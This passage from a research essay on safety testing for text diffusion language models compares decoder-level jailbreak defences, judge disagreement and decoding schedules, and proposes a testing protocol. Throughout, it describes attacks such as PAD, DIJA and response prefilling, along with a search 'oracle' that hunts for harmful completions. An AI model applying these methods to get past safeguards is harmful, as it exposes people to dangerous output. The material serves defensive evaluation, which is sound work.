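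Attackers who know about the audit also do better. PAD succeeded 24% of the time on LLaDA and 37% on Dream when both defences were active. Automatically tuning the prompts to lower the measured distance raised these rates to 66% and 85%.

### Steering away from known harmful text

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, change the predictions themselves. Their method, SAD, uses a collection of 500 to 1,000 harmful texts. At each step, it measures how well each text matches the tokens committed so far, then averages the words that the best-matching texts have at every masked position. If p is the model's probability for a token and u is the token's probability in this harmful average, SAD replaces p with a new probability proportional to

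$$\frac{p^{\,1+w}}{u^{\,w}}$$

The strength w grows as the response becomes more similar to the harmful texts. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the harmful average gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With w = 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.8. If the harmful average is evenly split, the same formula raises "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.69, because p is still raised to a power above one. SAD therefore acts like a lower temperature when the harmful average favors no token, making the model's most likely token even more likely.

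SAD is active only during a chosen window of steps, and w is zero outside it. Guidance that stays strong for too long can degrade the text. In the jailbreak tests, the window covered roughly the first 30% of 64 steps. In a separate test of whether a small model would reproduce its training data, keeping SAD on for three quarters of the steps worked better than stopping halfway, and the starting point made little difference.

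The best window probably depends on what the safeguard is meant to prevent. *Learn and Steer* (2026), a study of four diffusion models, found that the topic of a response was settled within the first 2% of denoising, while its sentiment emerged gradually over 20%. SAD cannot change a token once the decoder has committed it, so a window that opens too late will miss anything settled earlier.

The table gives results on WildJailbreak prompts, with and without an added attack.

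| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with SAD | Dream | Dream with SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, no added attack | 4.6% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Refusals, no added attack | 87.4% | 6.6% | 83.2% | 40.7% |
| Harmful responses, PAD | 45.6% | 29.6% | 15.4% | 14.8% |
| Harmful responses, DIJA | 59.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 54.8% |

SAD clearly helped LLaDA against PAD, but the refusal rates are hard to interpret. With no added attack, LLaDA refused 87.4% of the prompts without SAD and 6.6% with it, yet hardly any more responses counted as harmful. About 89% of the responses with SAD were therefore neither refusals nor harmful according to the judges. These responses could be harmless answers, refusals in unusual wording or broken text. Yusuf, Jiang and Park acknowledge that their judges may be sensitive to style. They also report the setting with the lowest attack success rate for each defence,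 which makes the gains look somewhat larger than an operator should expect.

SAD starts from an exact mathematical identity, but the working version approximates several of its terms. Yusuf, Jiang and Park state that it is "not a safety certificate".

Their experiments also tested DiffuGuard independently. It left PAD's success rate on LLaDA essentially unchanged (46.4%, against 45.6% with no defence), although Li and colleagues had reported a 34-point fall using different requests and a different judge. But it cut DIJA's success rate on Dream from 61.7% to 6.4%.

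### Controls for steering and revision

The defence by Lee and colleagues rewrites a suspicious first block. It also adjusts the strength of its steering at every step by comparing the network's current activations with typical harmful and harmless ones.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin et al., 2026) combines a similar activation score with SAD. Its method, SADDER, applies SAD's correction only at positions where the activations are closer to those of harmful responses than to those of safe ones. An optional extension also masks the committed token with the highest harm score so that the model can predict it again.

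A control experiment checked whether the scores were useful by choosing the same number of positions at random. In the tests, base models, which have no safety training, continued 600 prompts from each of two datasets. The table shows the rate of unsafe responses with the scores minus the rate with random choice, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers favour the scores.

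| Use of the scores | LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | Dream, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing positions to steer | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.3) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) | −2.7 (−5.5 to 0.1) | +3.4 (0.8 to 5.9) |
| Choosing a committed token to revise | −3.4 (−6.3 to −0.6) | −6.1 (−9.1 to −3.1) | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.2) | −1.6 (−4.5 to 1.2) |

Using the scores to choose where to steer clearly helped in one case and clearly hurt in another. The scores were more useful for choosing which committed token to revise, at least on LLaDA. Without random controls, a reader could easily have credited the scores with gains that came from steering or revising regardless of position.

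A much simpler safeguard did better than SADDER on the same prompts. It generates eight responses and keeps the one that a separate model rates safest. This lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate on RealToxicityPrompts from 38.6% to 19.0%, compared with 29.4% for SADDER, without making the text less fluent. However, it used eight times as much computation and didn't help on UDLM, a different kind of diffusion model.

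An adapted version of the method by Lee and colleagues reached 22.4% on the same test, but GPT-2 perplexity rose from 21 to 225. Some of that gain probably came from damaged text.

### When the judges disagree

The clearest sign of damaged text comes from a retest of DiffuGuard by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues. They ran DIJA on Dream with 100 harmful requests and three seeds, and had three automatic judges score the same responses. Because DIJA leaves some of the attacker's words in the response, they also scored the model's words separately.

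| Judge | Whole response, no defence | Whole response, DiffuGuard | Model's words, no defence | Model's words, DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 33.3% | 76.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard | 80.7% | 84.0% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| WildGuard | 97.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

According to the first judge, DiffuGuard prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but according to the other two, it made almost no difference. The attacker's words explain part of Llama Guard's high scores, but the judges' scores still differ widely when based only on what the model wrote.

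The HarmBench classifier tests whether the response carries out the requested behaviour, while the other two judges test for unsafe or harmful content. Garbled text about a dangerous subject could therefore count as harmful under those two without carrying out the request. The text was very poor, with perplexity rising from 11 to 537, which is consistent with a repair that rewrites most of a response in a few steps.

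The 33.3% figure is weak evidence that the model refuses, though a garbled response may still be useless to an attacker. The repair can also damage refusals that were already working. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues gave Dream 200 plain unsafe prompts from XSTest. According to WildGuard, Dream refused 99.5% of them without DiffuGuard and 75.8% with it, and the share of harmful responses rose from zero to 23.2%. One likely reason is that the repair bans the words the decoder first wrote, even if they were a refusal.

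WildGuard may overstate this harm, because it also marked 14.3% of Dream's responses to safe prompts as harmful when DiffuGuard was active, up from 2.2%. It may be classifying broken text as harmful. When the audit threshold was set to 0.5 instead, refusals of unsafe prompts recovered to 99.2%. But in the DIJA test, a version with that threshold lowered the HarmBench rate only to 69.3%. That version couldn't rewrite the attacker's words, which may also have weakened its protection.

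Human judgments support DiffuGuard more strongly. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 responses from each dataset to judge whether the model tried to refuse. Under PAD, the human-rated attack success rate fell from 91.5% to 21.5% on LLaDA and from 90.0% to 30.5% on Dream. The defended models in this check also had the self-reminder, which alone had lowered PAD's success rate on LLaDA from 94% to 31%, so we can't tell how many of the refusals came from the decoder.

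SADDER's results also depend on the judge. Its best version lowered PAD's success rate on Dream from 51.7% to 42.7% as measured by the HarmBench classifier, but the rate rose from 66% to 69% as measured by WildGuard.

### When a provider can enforce the decoder

Defenders can reasonably reply to the objection that these safeguards disappear with the decoder by saying that a provider that controls the decoder can make sure it doesn't change. DiffuGuard's threat model makes this assumption. The defender has full access to the network's internal states. The attacker can send prompts and, in the stronger cases, read the model's probabilities or put text into the blank response, but cannot switch off the defence.

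The reply holds for a service that keeps the weights on the provider's servers and doesn't let users choose another decoder. Every route to the model must also use the safeguard, including any faster mode and any tool that fills gaps in existing text. Under these conditions, a decoder-level safeguard has the advantage that the provider can add or adjust it without retraining the model.

Safeguards built into the decoder don't carry over to downloaded weights. LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA are open models, and a company that downloads LLaDA and runs it with standard software, perhaps unaware of DiffuGuard, gets an average attack success rate of 47.1% instead of the 31.1% with DiffuGuard. Yusuf, Jiang and Park see open release as a reason to use SAD, because anyone can add it to a finished model, but the original developer can't rely on operators to do so. A2D trains its refusals into the weights,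 so they remain when someone downloads the model, although further training could remove them.

Even a provider with full control can weaken its safeguard by making the model faster. DiffuGuard's noise formula needs the total number of steps, N, in advance. A decoder that uses a confidence threshold has no fixed N and no set quota of positions to fill, so it can't use the formula as written. If an operator using SAD cuts generation from 64 steps to 16 and keeps SAD's window at 18 steps, SAD stays on throughout. If the operator keeps the window at 30% of the steps, SAD gets about five chances to correct the response instead of about 18. Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested neither version.

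## What do deployers change, and what should a safety evaluation vary?

Deployers mostly change the decoding schedule to make a model faster or more accurate. The papers that introduce new decoders report gains in speed, mathematics and programming, but their main results don't include refusals. A safety evaluation should therefore state which schedules it covers, test others besides the default, and measure the worst setting again before reporting it. For a fast diffusion model, generating the responses for such a test could take a few hours on one graphics processor.

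### Who controls the schedule?

An operator who downloads a model's weights controls the whole schedule. On a hosted service, the provider controls it and can change it without telling anyone. Users who send requests from their own programs, through the service's API, can change only the settings the provider exposes.

Providers now expose few sampling settings on many chat models. Moonshot AI marks temperature and top-p as unchangeable for Kimi K2.6, although its documentation lists their values as defaults for older models. According to AI API Radar's *Claude Fable 5*, a third-party guide, Anthropic's API returns an error when a request to that model sets temperature, top-p or top-k. Two older Claude models accept either temperature or top-p but not both, according to AWS's *Request and Response*. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that says only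 the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, notes that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off.

| Model | Sampling settings open to API users |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Neither temperature nor top-p |
| Claude Fable 5 | None of temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, not both |
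| GPT-5 reasoning models | Generally none |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | Temperature and top-p |

These limits prevent users from trying a range of sampling settings, but users can still send the same request many times. The limits also don't control how the response begins. Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message* includes an example in which the user supplies the first words of the response. Safety tests of services that offer this feature should include it.

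Outsiders know much less about the schedule of Mercury 2, a closed diffusion model from Inception. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Mercury 2*, describes "parallel refinement" at about 1,000 tokens per second. The documentation of LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers' models, lists temperature, maximum length and four levels of reasoning effort among the settings, but no unmasking order, number of steps or revision rule. An example from the hosting company Baseten shows that the successor, Mercury 2.5, also has a reasoning-effort setting. Higher effort might lengthen the model's reasoning, change the denoising, or do both.

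Outside evaluators can test whether Mercury 2's refusals change with temperature or reasoning effort, but they can't vary its unmasking order, and they might not notice if Inception changed it. Even measuring the model's speed takes some guesswork. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) estimates it at 547 to 600 tokens per second, based on the response times of a public API, and lists the model's size as unknown.

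### Why operators replace the decoder

LLaDA's original decoder is slow, so operators have a strong reason to replace it. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up decoding without retraining the model. At each step, its decoder commits every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9, instead of a fixed number of tokens. It also stores the network's intermediate results for text outside the current block and reuses them until the block is finished.

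Left-to-right models can reuse stored results without changing their predictions, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. In a diffusion model, each new token can affect the results at every other position, so the stored results gradually go out of date. Reusing them therefore changes the model's predictions as well as its speed.

| LLaDA with 256 positions | Original decoder | Storage only | Threshold only | Both |
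|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 41.5% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.1% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 54.0% |
| Tokens per second on GSM8K | 6.7 | 21.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 |

An operator who adopts both changes gets eight times the speed and loses less than a point of mathematics accuracy. With 1,024 positions, the speed-up reaches 27.6 times. The largest loss is on following instructions, where storage alone lowers the score by 3.5 points, though by only half a point with 512 positions. Instruction following is the closest of these tests to safety, but a model can follow formatting instructions less reliably and still refuse just as often.

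Wu and colleagues also prove when the threshold rule is harmless under greedy decoding. Suppose the decoder commits n tokens in one step, each with a probability above 1 − ε. Together they have a probability above 1 − nε. Any other combination differs in at least one position, so its probability is below ε. The parallel choice therefore matches the one-at-a-time choice whenever

$$(n+1)\,\varepsilon\le 1$$

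At a threshold of 0.9, this covers up to nine tokens per step, but the threshold rule sets no maximum. Wu and colleagues propose a variant that uses the same formula to limit the number.

The guarantee is weaker when the decoder samples, because the probability of any outcome at that step can change by up to (3n − 1)ε/2. For four tokens with probabilities above 0.99, that is 5.5 percentage points. For nine tokens with probabilities above 0.9, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it provides no guarantee. Both results also assume that the network's predictions come from a single joint distribution, and neither covers the effect of stored results.

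### Decoders that learn the order

Other decoders, such as Xu and colleagues', use a small trained network to choose the decoding order. Sakurai and colleagues trained one with 856,000 parameters, about 0.01% of LLaDA's size, on examples from runs that reached the right answer to mathematics problems. They found that a network of this kind saves time overall once it cuts the number of steps by about 10%.

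In *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the decoding order depends on the prompt. The decoder starts from a confidence-based rule and learns when to favour earlier positions, positions near existing text, or gaps with text on both sides. Average task success rises from 32.0% to 48.2% according to the abstract, but from 30.6% to 50.5% according to the introduction. The method takes 5% more time, which many operators would accept for either gain.

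These gains, and those of Xu and colleagues, were measured on puzzles, mathematics, programming and similar reasoning tasks. A decoder trained on such tasks might handle refusals well, but its training did not optimize for that. A prompt-dependent order also makes testing harder, because a harmful request can get a different order from the harmless requests that developers used to check the decoder. Evaluators would need to run the learned decoder itself on harmful requests, since results for fixed orders may not apply to it.

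### DiffusionGemma: weights and sampler trained together

DiffusionGemma, announced in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), ties the weights more closely to a schedule. Google DeepMind made this open model by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model, to write blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens instead of masks. At every step, the decoder keeps the predictions with the lowest entropy, up to a total entropy of about 0.1, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

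The decoder can also change a token it kept at an earlier step, as long as the block is unfinished. This revision is part of DiffusionGemma's normal operation, but researchers measured most of the safety results for LLaDA and Dream without it, so those results may not carry over.

The recommended sampler takes at most 48 steps per block and lowers the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4. It stops early if the average entropy falls below 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same in two consecutive steps. In practice it takes about 12 steps, or one pass through the network for every 20 tokens.

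Training the model to decode in so few steps made a large difference. After the first stage of training, the model often fell into endless repetition under this sampler. The repetition made its predictions very confident, which triggered the early stop. A second stage rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. Quality kept improving up to 192 steps before the second stage, but improved little beyond 48 after it. A safety test that used the recommended sampler before the second stage could have counted many repetitive outputs as harmless responses.

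Fine-tuning can change the number of steps even when the operator changes no settings. With the sampler deciding when to stop, fine-tuning on Sudoku cut the average from 41 steps to 11, while fine-tuning on medical questions raised it from 18 to 32. This is another reason for evaluators to record the number of steps actually taken.

DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right. Doing so raised its score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 69.1% to 84.2%, but reduced its average speed across benchmarks from 1,479 tokens per second to 204. Google DeepMind suggests choosing a mode for each request according to its difficulty and how quickly the user needs an answer. A service that did this would need to test both decoders and the rule that chooses between them.

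The technical report's benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, programming, images, instructions and tool use, but not refusals. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, reports "minimal policy violations" and a clear improvement over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. The card describes only one model but attributes the result to "all model sizes", so some of the wording may refer to the wider Gemma 4 family. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, says that all the evaluations used the recommended sampler. None of these documents compares safety between samplers or between the two modes.

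Gemma 3 may also be a weak safety baseline. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. It used only three random seeds, too few to establish that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that each new version is as safe as the last, especially when it generates text differently.

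### What benchmarks leave open

Most jailbreak evaluations use greedy decoding, according to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, but deployed models usually sample. The eight open models in that study had default temperatures from 0.6 to 1 and default top-p values from 0.6 to 0.95. Greedy evaluations therefore test a schedule that many operators don't use.

A benchmark's name identifies the requests that evaluators sent, but often not the decoding schedule they used. Researchers have run HarmBench requests on diffusion models with different response lengths, numbers of decoding steps and decoding orders. Two HarmBench attack success rates are comparable only if the schedules match or if someone has shown that the difference in schedule doesn't affect the results.

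### Searching for harmful responses

A few samples can miss a harmful response that a model rarely gives. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* proposes searching for one with a "jailbreak oracle". The oracle takes a model, a request, a decoding strategy and a judge, and looks for a response that the judge labels harmful and that is likely enough to matter.

A fixed probability threshold wouldn't work, because every long response has a tiny probability. The threshold for a response of n tokens is therefore relative:

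$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_n$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the average probability of the first n tokens of ordinary responses, and ε is usually 10⁻⁴. The oracle first draws ten samples. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations for up to ten minutes, using a judge's scores to decide which branches to follow first.

The table compares this search with ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. It shows the share of 128 harmful requests for which each method found a harmful response.

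| Model | Sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

These results used each model's default settings, which for Llama 3.1 8B are a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6. With top-k instead of top-p, the search succeeded on more than 90% of requests, even when k was only 5, probably because top-k keeps the alternatives that top-p removes when the model is confident in refusing.

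The 90% figure means that a harmful path exists within the search limits, not that users would see harmful responses 90% of the time. The study equates an ε of 10⁻⁴ with about one harmful response in 10,000, but that doesn't follow from the definition. If ordinary responses of some length have an average probability of one in a million, the search at that ε can return a harmful response whose probability is one in ten billion. Many similar harmful responses could together be much more likely, but the oracle doesn't calculate their total probability. The search's success rate also depends on ε, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 12.5% of requests with ε at 1 to 31.3% with ε at 10⁻⁸.

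A failed search is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the search may have run out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found harmful responses for 31 of the 128 requests, ran out of time on 89, and finished without finding one on only eight.

For 30 requests, the search failed under Llama's default settings but succeeded under every alternative tested. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* suggests that safety training may have overfitted to the default settings. But the search under those settings ran to completion without success on only eight requests, so it must have run out of time on at least 22 of the 30. Those requests may also have harmful responses under the default settings that are harder to find.

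The oracle found no harmful responses from a model with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse even when trainers disturb its internal activations. With top-k set to 5, it found them for only 2.3% of requests. This suggests that training can protect many branches of the tree, not just the most likely one.

The oracle is most useful as a second test, after evaluators have used sampling to estimate how often a model fails. It takes up to 21 hours per setting for 128 requests. Extending it to diffusion models would be harder, because the search would have to branch over positions as well as tokens, and revision could undo a branch that already looked harmful.

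### A protocol for testing across schedules

The following procedure would support a claim that a model is safe over a stated range of schedules.

1. List the permitted schedules, including the software version, any faster modes and every setting that users can change.
2. Keep the weights, system prompt and requests the same while changing the schedule.
3. Test the default and a sample of the other permitted schedules.
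4. Send plain harmful requests, requests with attacks, and harmless requests under each schedule.
5. Score the complete final response with two judges, have people check a sample, and measure fluency.
6. Report the result for every setting, then measure the worst one again with fresh seeds. Report separately how many requests failed under at least one setting.
7. Repeat a smaller version of the test whenever the decoder changes.

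The table suggests values for a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA. The first value in each row is an example of an operator's default.

| Setting | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Unmasking order | Confidence-based, left to right, right to left, random, margin |
| Tokens per step | One, four, all above a confidence threshold |
| Block length | 32, 8, the whole response |
| Response length | 256, 128, 1,024 |
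| Temperature | 0.7, 0, 1 |
| Truncation | None, top-p of 0.9, top-k of 20 |
| Revision of committed tokens | Off, on |

Evaluators of DiffusionGemma could vary the maximum number of steps, the entropy limit, the temperatures and the rule for stopping early, and then test the left-to-right mode. For a hosted model, evaluators might only need to vary the provider's own modes and whatever settings users can change.

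Harmless requests show whether a low attack success rate comes from refusals or from a broken decoder. Fluency scores alone can miss endless repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Yusuf and colleagues set a good example by scoring attacks with two judges, measuring perplexity and compute use, and sending 250 harmless requests with three seeds. One version of their method cut Dream's refusals of harmless requests by 35 points, but the rate of harmful responses to matching unsafe requests rose from zero to 6.9%.

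Safety evaluations also need to score refusal and harmfulness separately. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, two judges agreed 96.2% of the time on whether the model had refused. Their agreement on whether a response was harmful was only 0.15 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have overstated attack success by a factor of 2 to 3 in one kind of test and 6 to 16 in another.

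Judges should read to the end of the response. *Beyond Token Positions* includes an example in which a model refuses, then says "Sure" and gives the harmful instructions. The study's four judges disagreed somewhat on the attack success rate but agreed that the proposed defence lowered it. Agreement among judges on whether the rate rose or fell is stronger evidence about a change of schedule than any single judge's percentage.

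### How much the numbers can tell

If a model fails on 20 of 160 requests under one schedule, the measured failure rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 19%. If it fails on none of the 160, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.9%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 requests with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. These bounds apply only to requests like the ones tested, under the schedule tested.

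Extra seeds add less information than extra requests. Five seeds on each of 160 requests give 800 responses, but a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. If the correlation between responses to the same request is 0.5, the 800 responses are worth only about 267 independent ones:

$$\frac{800}{1+(5-1)\times 0.5}\approx 267$$

Comparing schedules on the same requests makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 20 of 160 requests fail under the old schedule and 30 of 160 fail under the new one. If the schedules were equally safe and the two tests used different requests, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Now suppose both tests used the same requests, with 18 failing under both schedules, two only under the old one and 12 only under the new one. If the schedules were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1%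 of the time.

Testing many settings creates the opposite problem, because the worst result will look bad partly by chance. If a model's true failure rate were 5% under each of 45 schedules, and each test used 160 independent requests, the worst schedule would typically show a rate of about 9%. Measuring that schedule again with fresh seeds removes most of this exaggeration. If the schedule uses greedy decoding, a new seed doesn't change the output, so the evaluators need new requests.

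Evaluators should report the share of requests that fail under at least one schedule. Repeated draws can raise this share even if changing the schedule has no effect, so evaluators should also report the share that fail at least once in the same number of draws under the default schedule.

### Choosing which schedules to test

The table of suggested values has 2,430 combinations, far too many to test. A practical plan is to start with the default and change one setting at a time, which takes 16 schedules. That would find most effects of single settings, but it would miss settings that are unsafe only in combination, such as a long response with many tokens per step.

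Testing random combinations can find some of these. A random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe combination if 10% of all combinations are unsafe, but only a 25% chance if 1% are. Evaluators can improve the odds by choosing more combinations that operators are likely to use or that have caused trouble before. For LLaDA and Dream, that means long responses and tests with text already in place. Evaluators can leave out near-duplicates, such as different truncation settings at a temperature of zero.

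Testing all 45 schedules (16 planned and 29 random) on 160 requests of each of the three kinds, with five seeds per request, would require 108,000 responses. At 256 tokens each, generating them would take about 1,150 hours at the speed Wu and colleagues measured for LLaDA's original decoder, about 140 hours at the speed of their faster decoder, or about five hours at DiffusionGemma's usual speed. These speeds are for one request at a time on one processor. Batching could reduce the totals, and slower schedules would raise them.

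Evaluators with less computing time could run every schedule with one seed, then use the remaining seeds only on the default and the few worst schedules. Adapting attacks to each schedule would take more computing time, so they could use fixed attack prompts in the first round and then adapt attacks only to the default and the worst schedules. Two judges would also have to score each response, which might take more computing time than generating it with a fast model.

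Retesting after an update can take much less work. If developers expect the new decoder to give exactly the same output, as with strict speculative decoding, they can first compare the texts. If many differ, they can run the same harmful and harmless requests under both decoders and examine the requests whose verdicts changed. Developers should run this check after introducing a new sampler, threshold, storage method or faster mode, and after fine-tuning if the sampler has an adaptive stopping rule.

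### If users can fine-tune the model anyway

One could object that testing decoders adds little for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. DiffusionGemma comes with a fine-tuning toolkit, and its Sudoku example trains only 8 million additional parameters on two GPUs.

The objection is sound when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model. A good result across many schedules is weak evidence about what a determined user could make the model do, so developers shouldn't cite it as evidence of protection against such a user.

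Most people who change a decoder have a different aim. Google's model card for DiffusionGemma showed nearly two million downloads in a month. Automated downloads probably inflate that figure, but some of the people who downloaded the model will run it for customers. A company that installs a faster decoder keeps the same weights, so it may assume that the developer's safety results still apply. If it tests only mathematics and programming, as the papers on faster decoders mostly do, it could miss that the model no longer refuses some harmful requests. Its customers can't fine-tune the model, but they would receive the new decoder's output.
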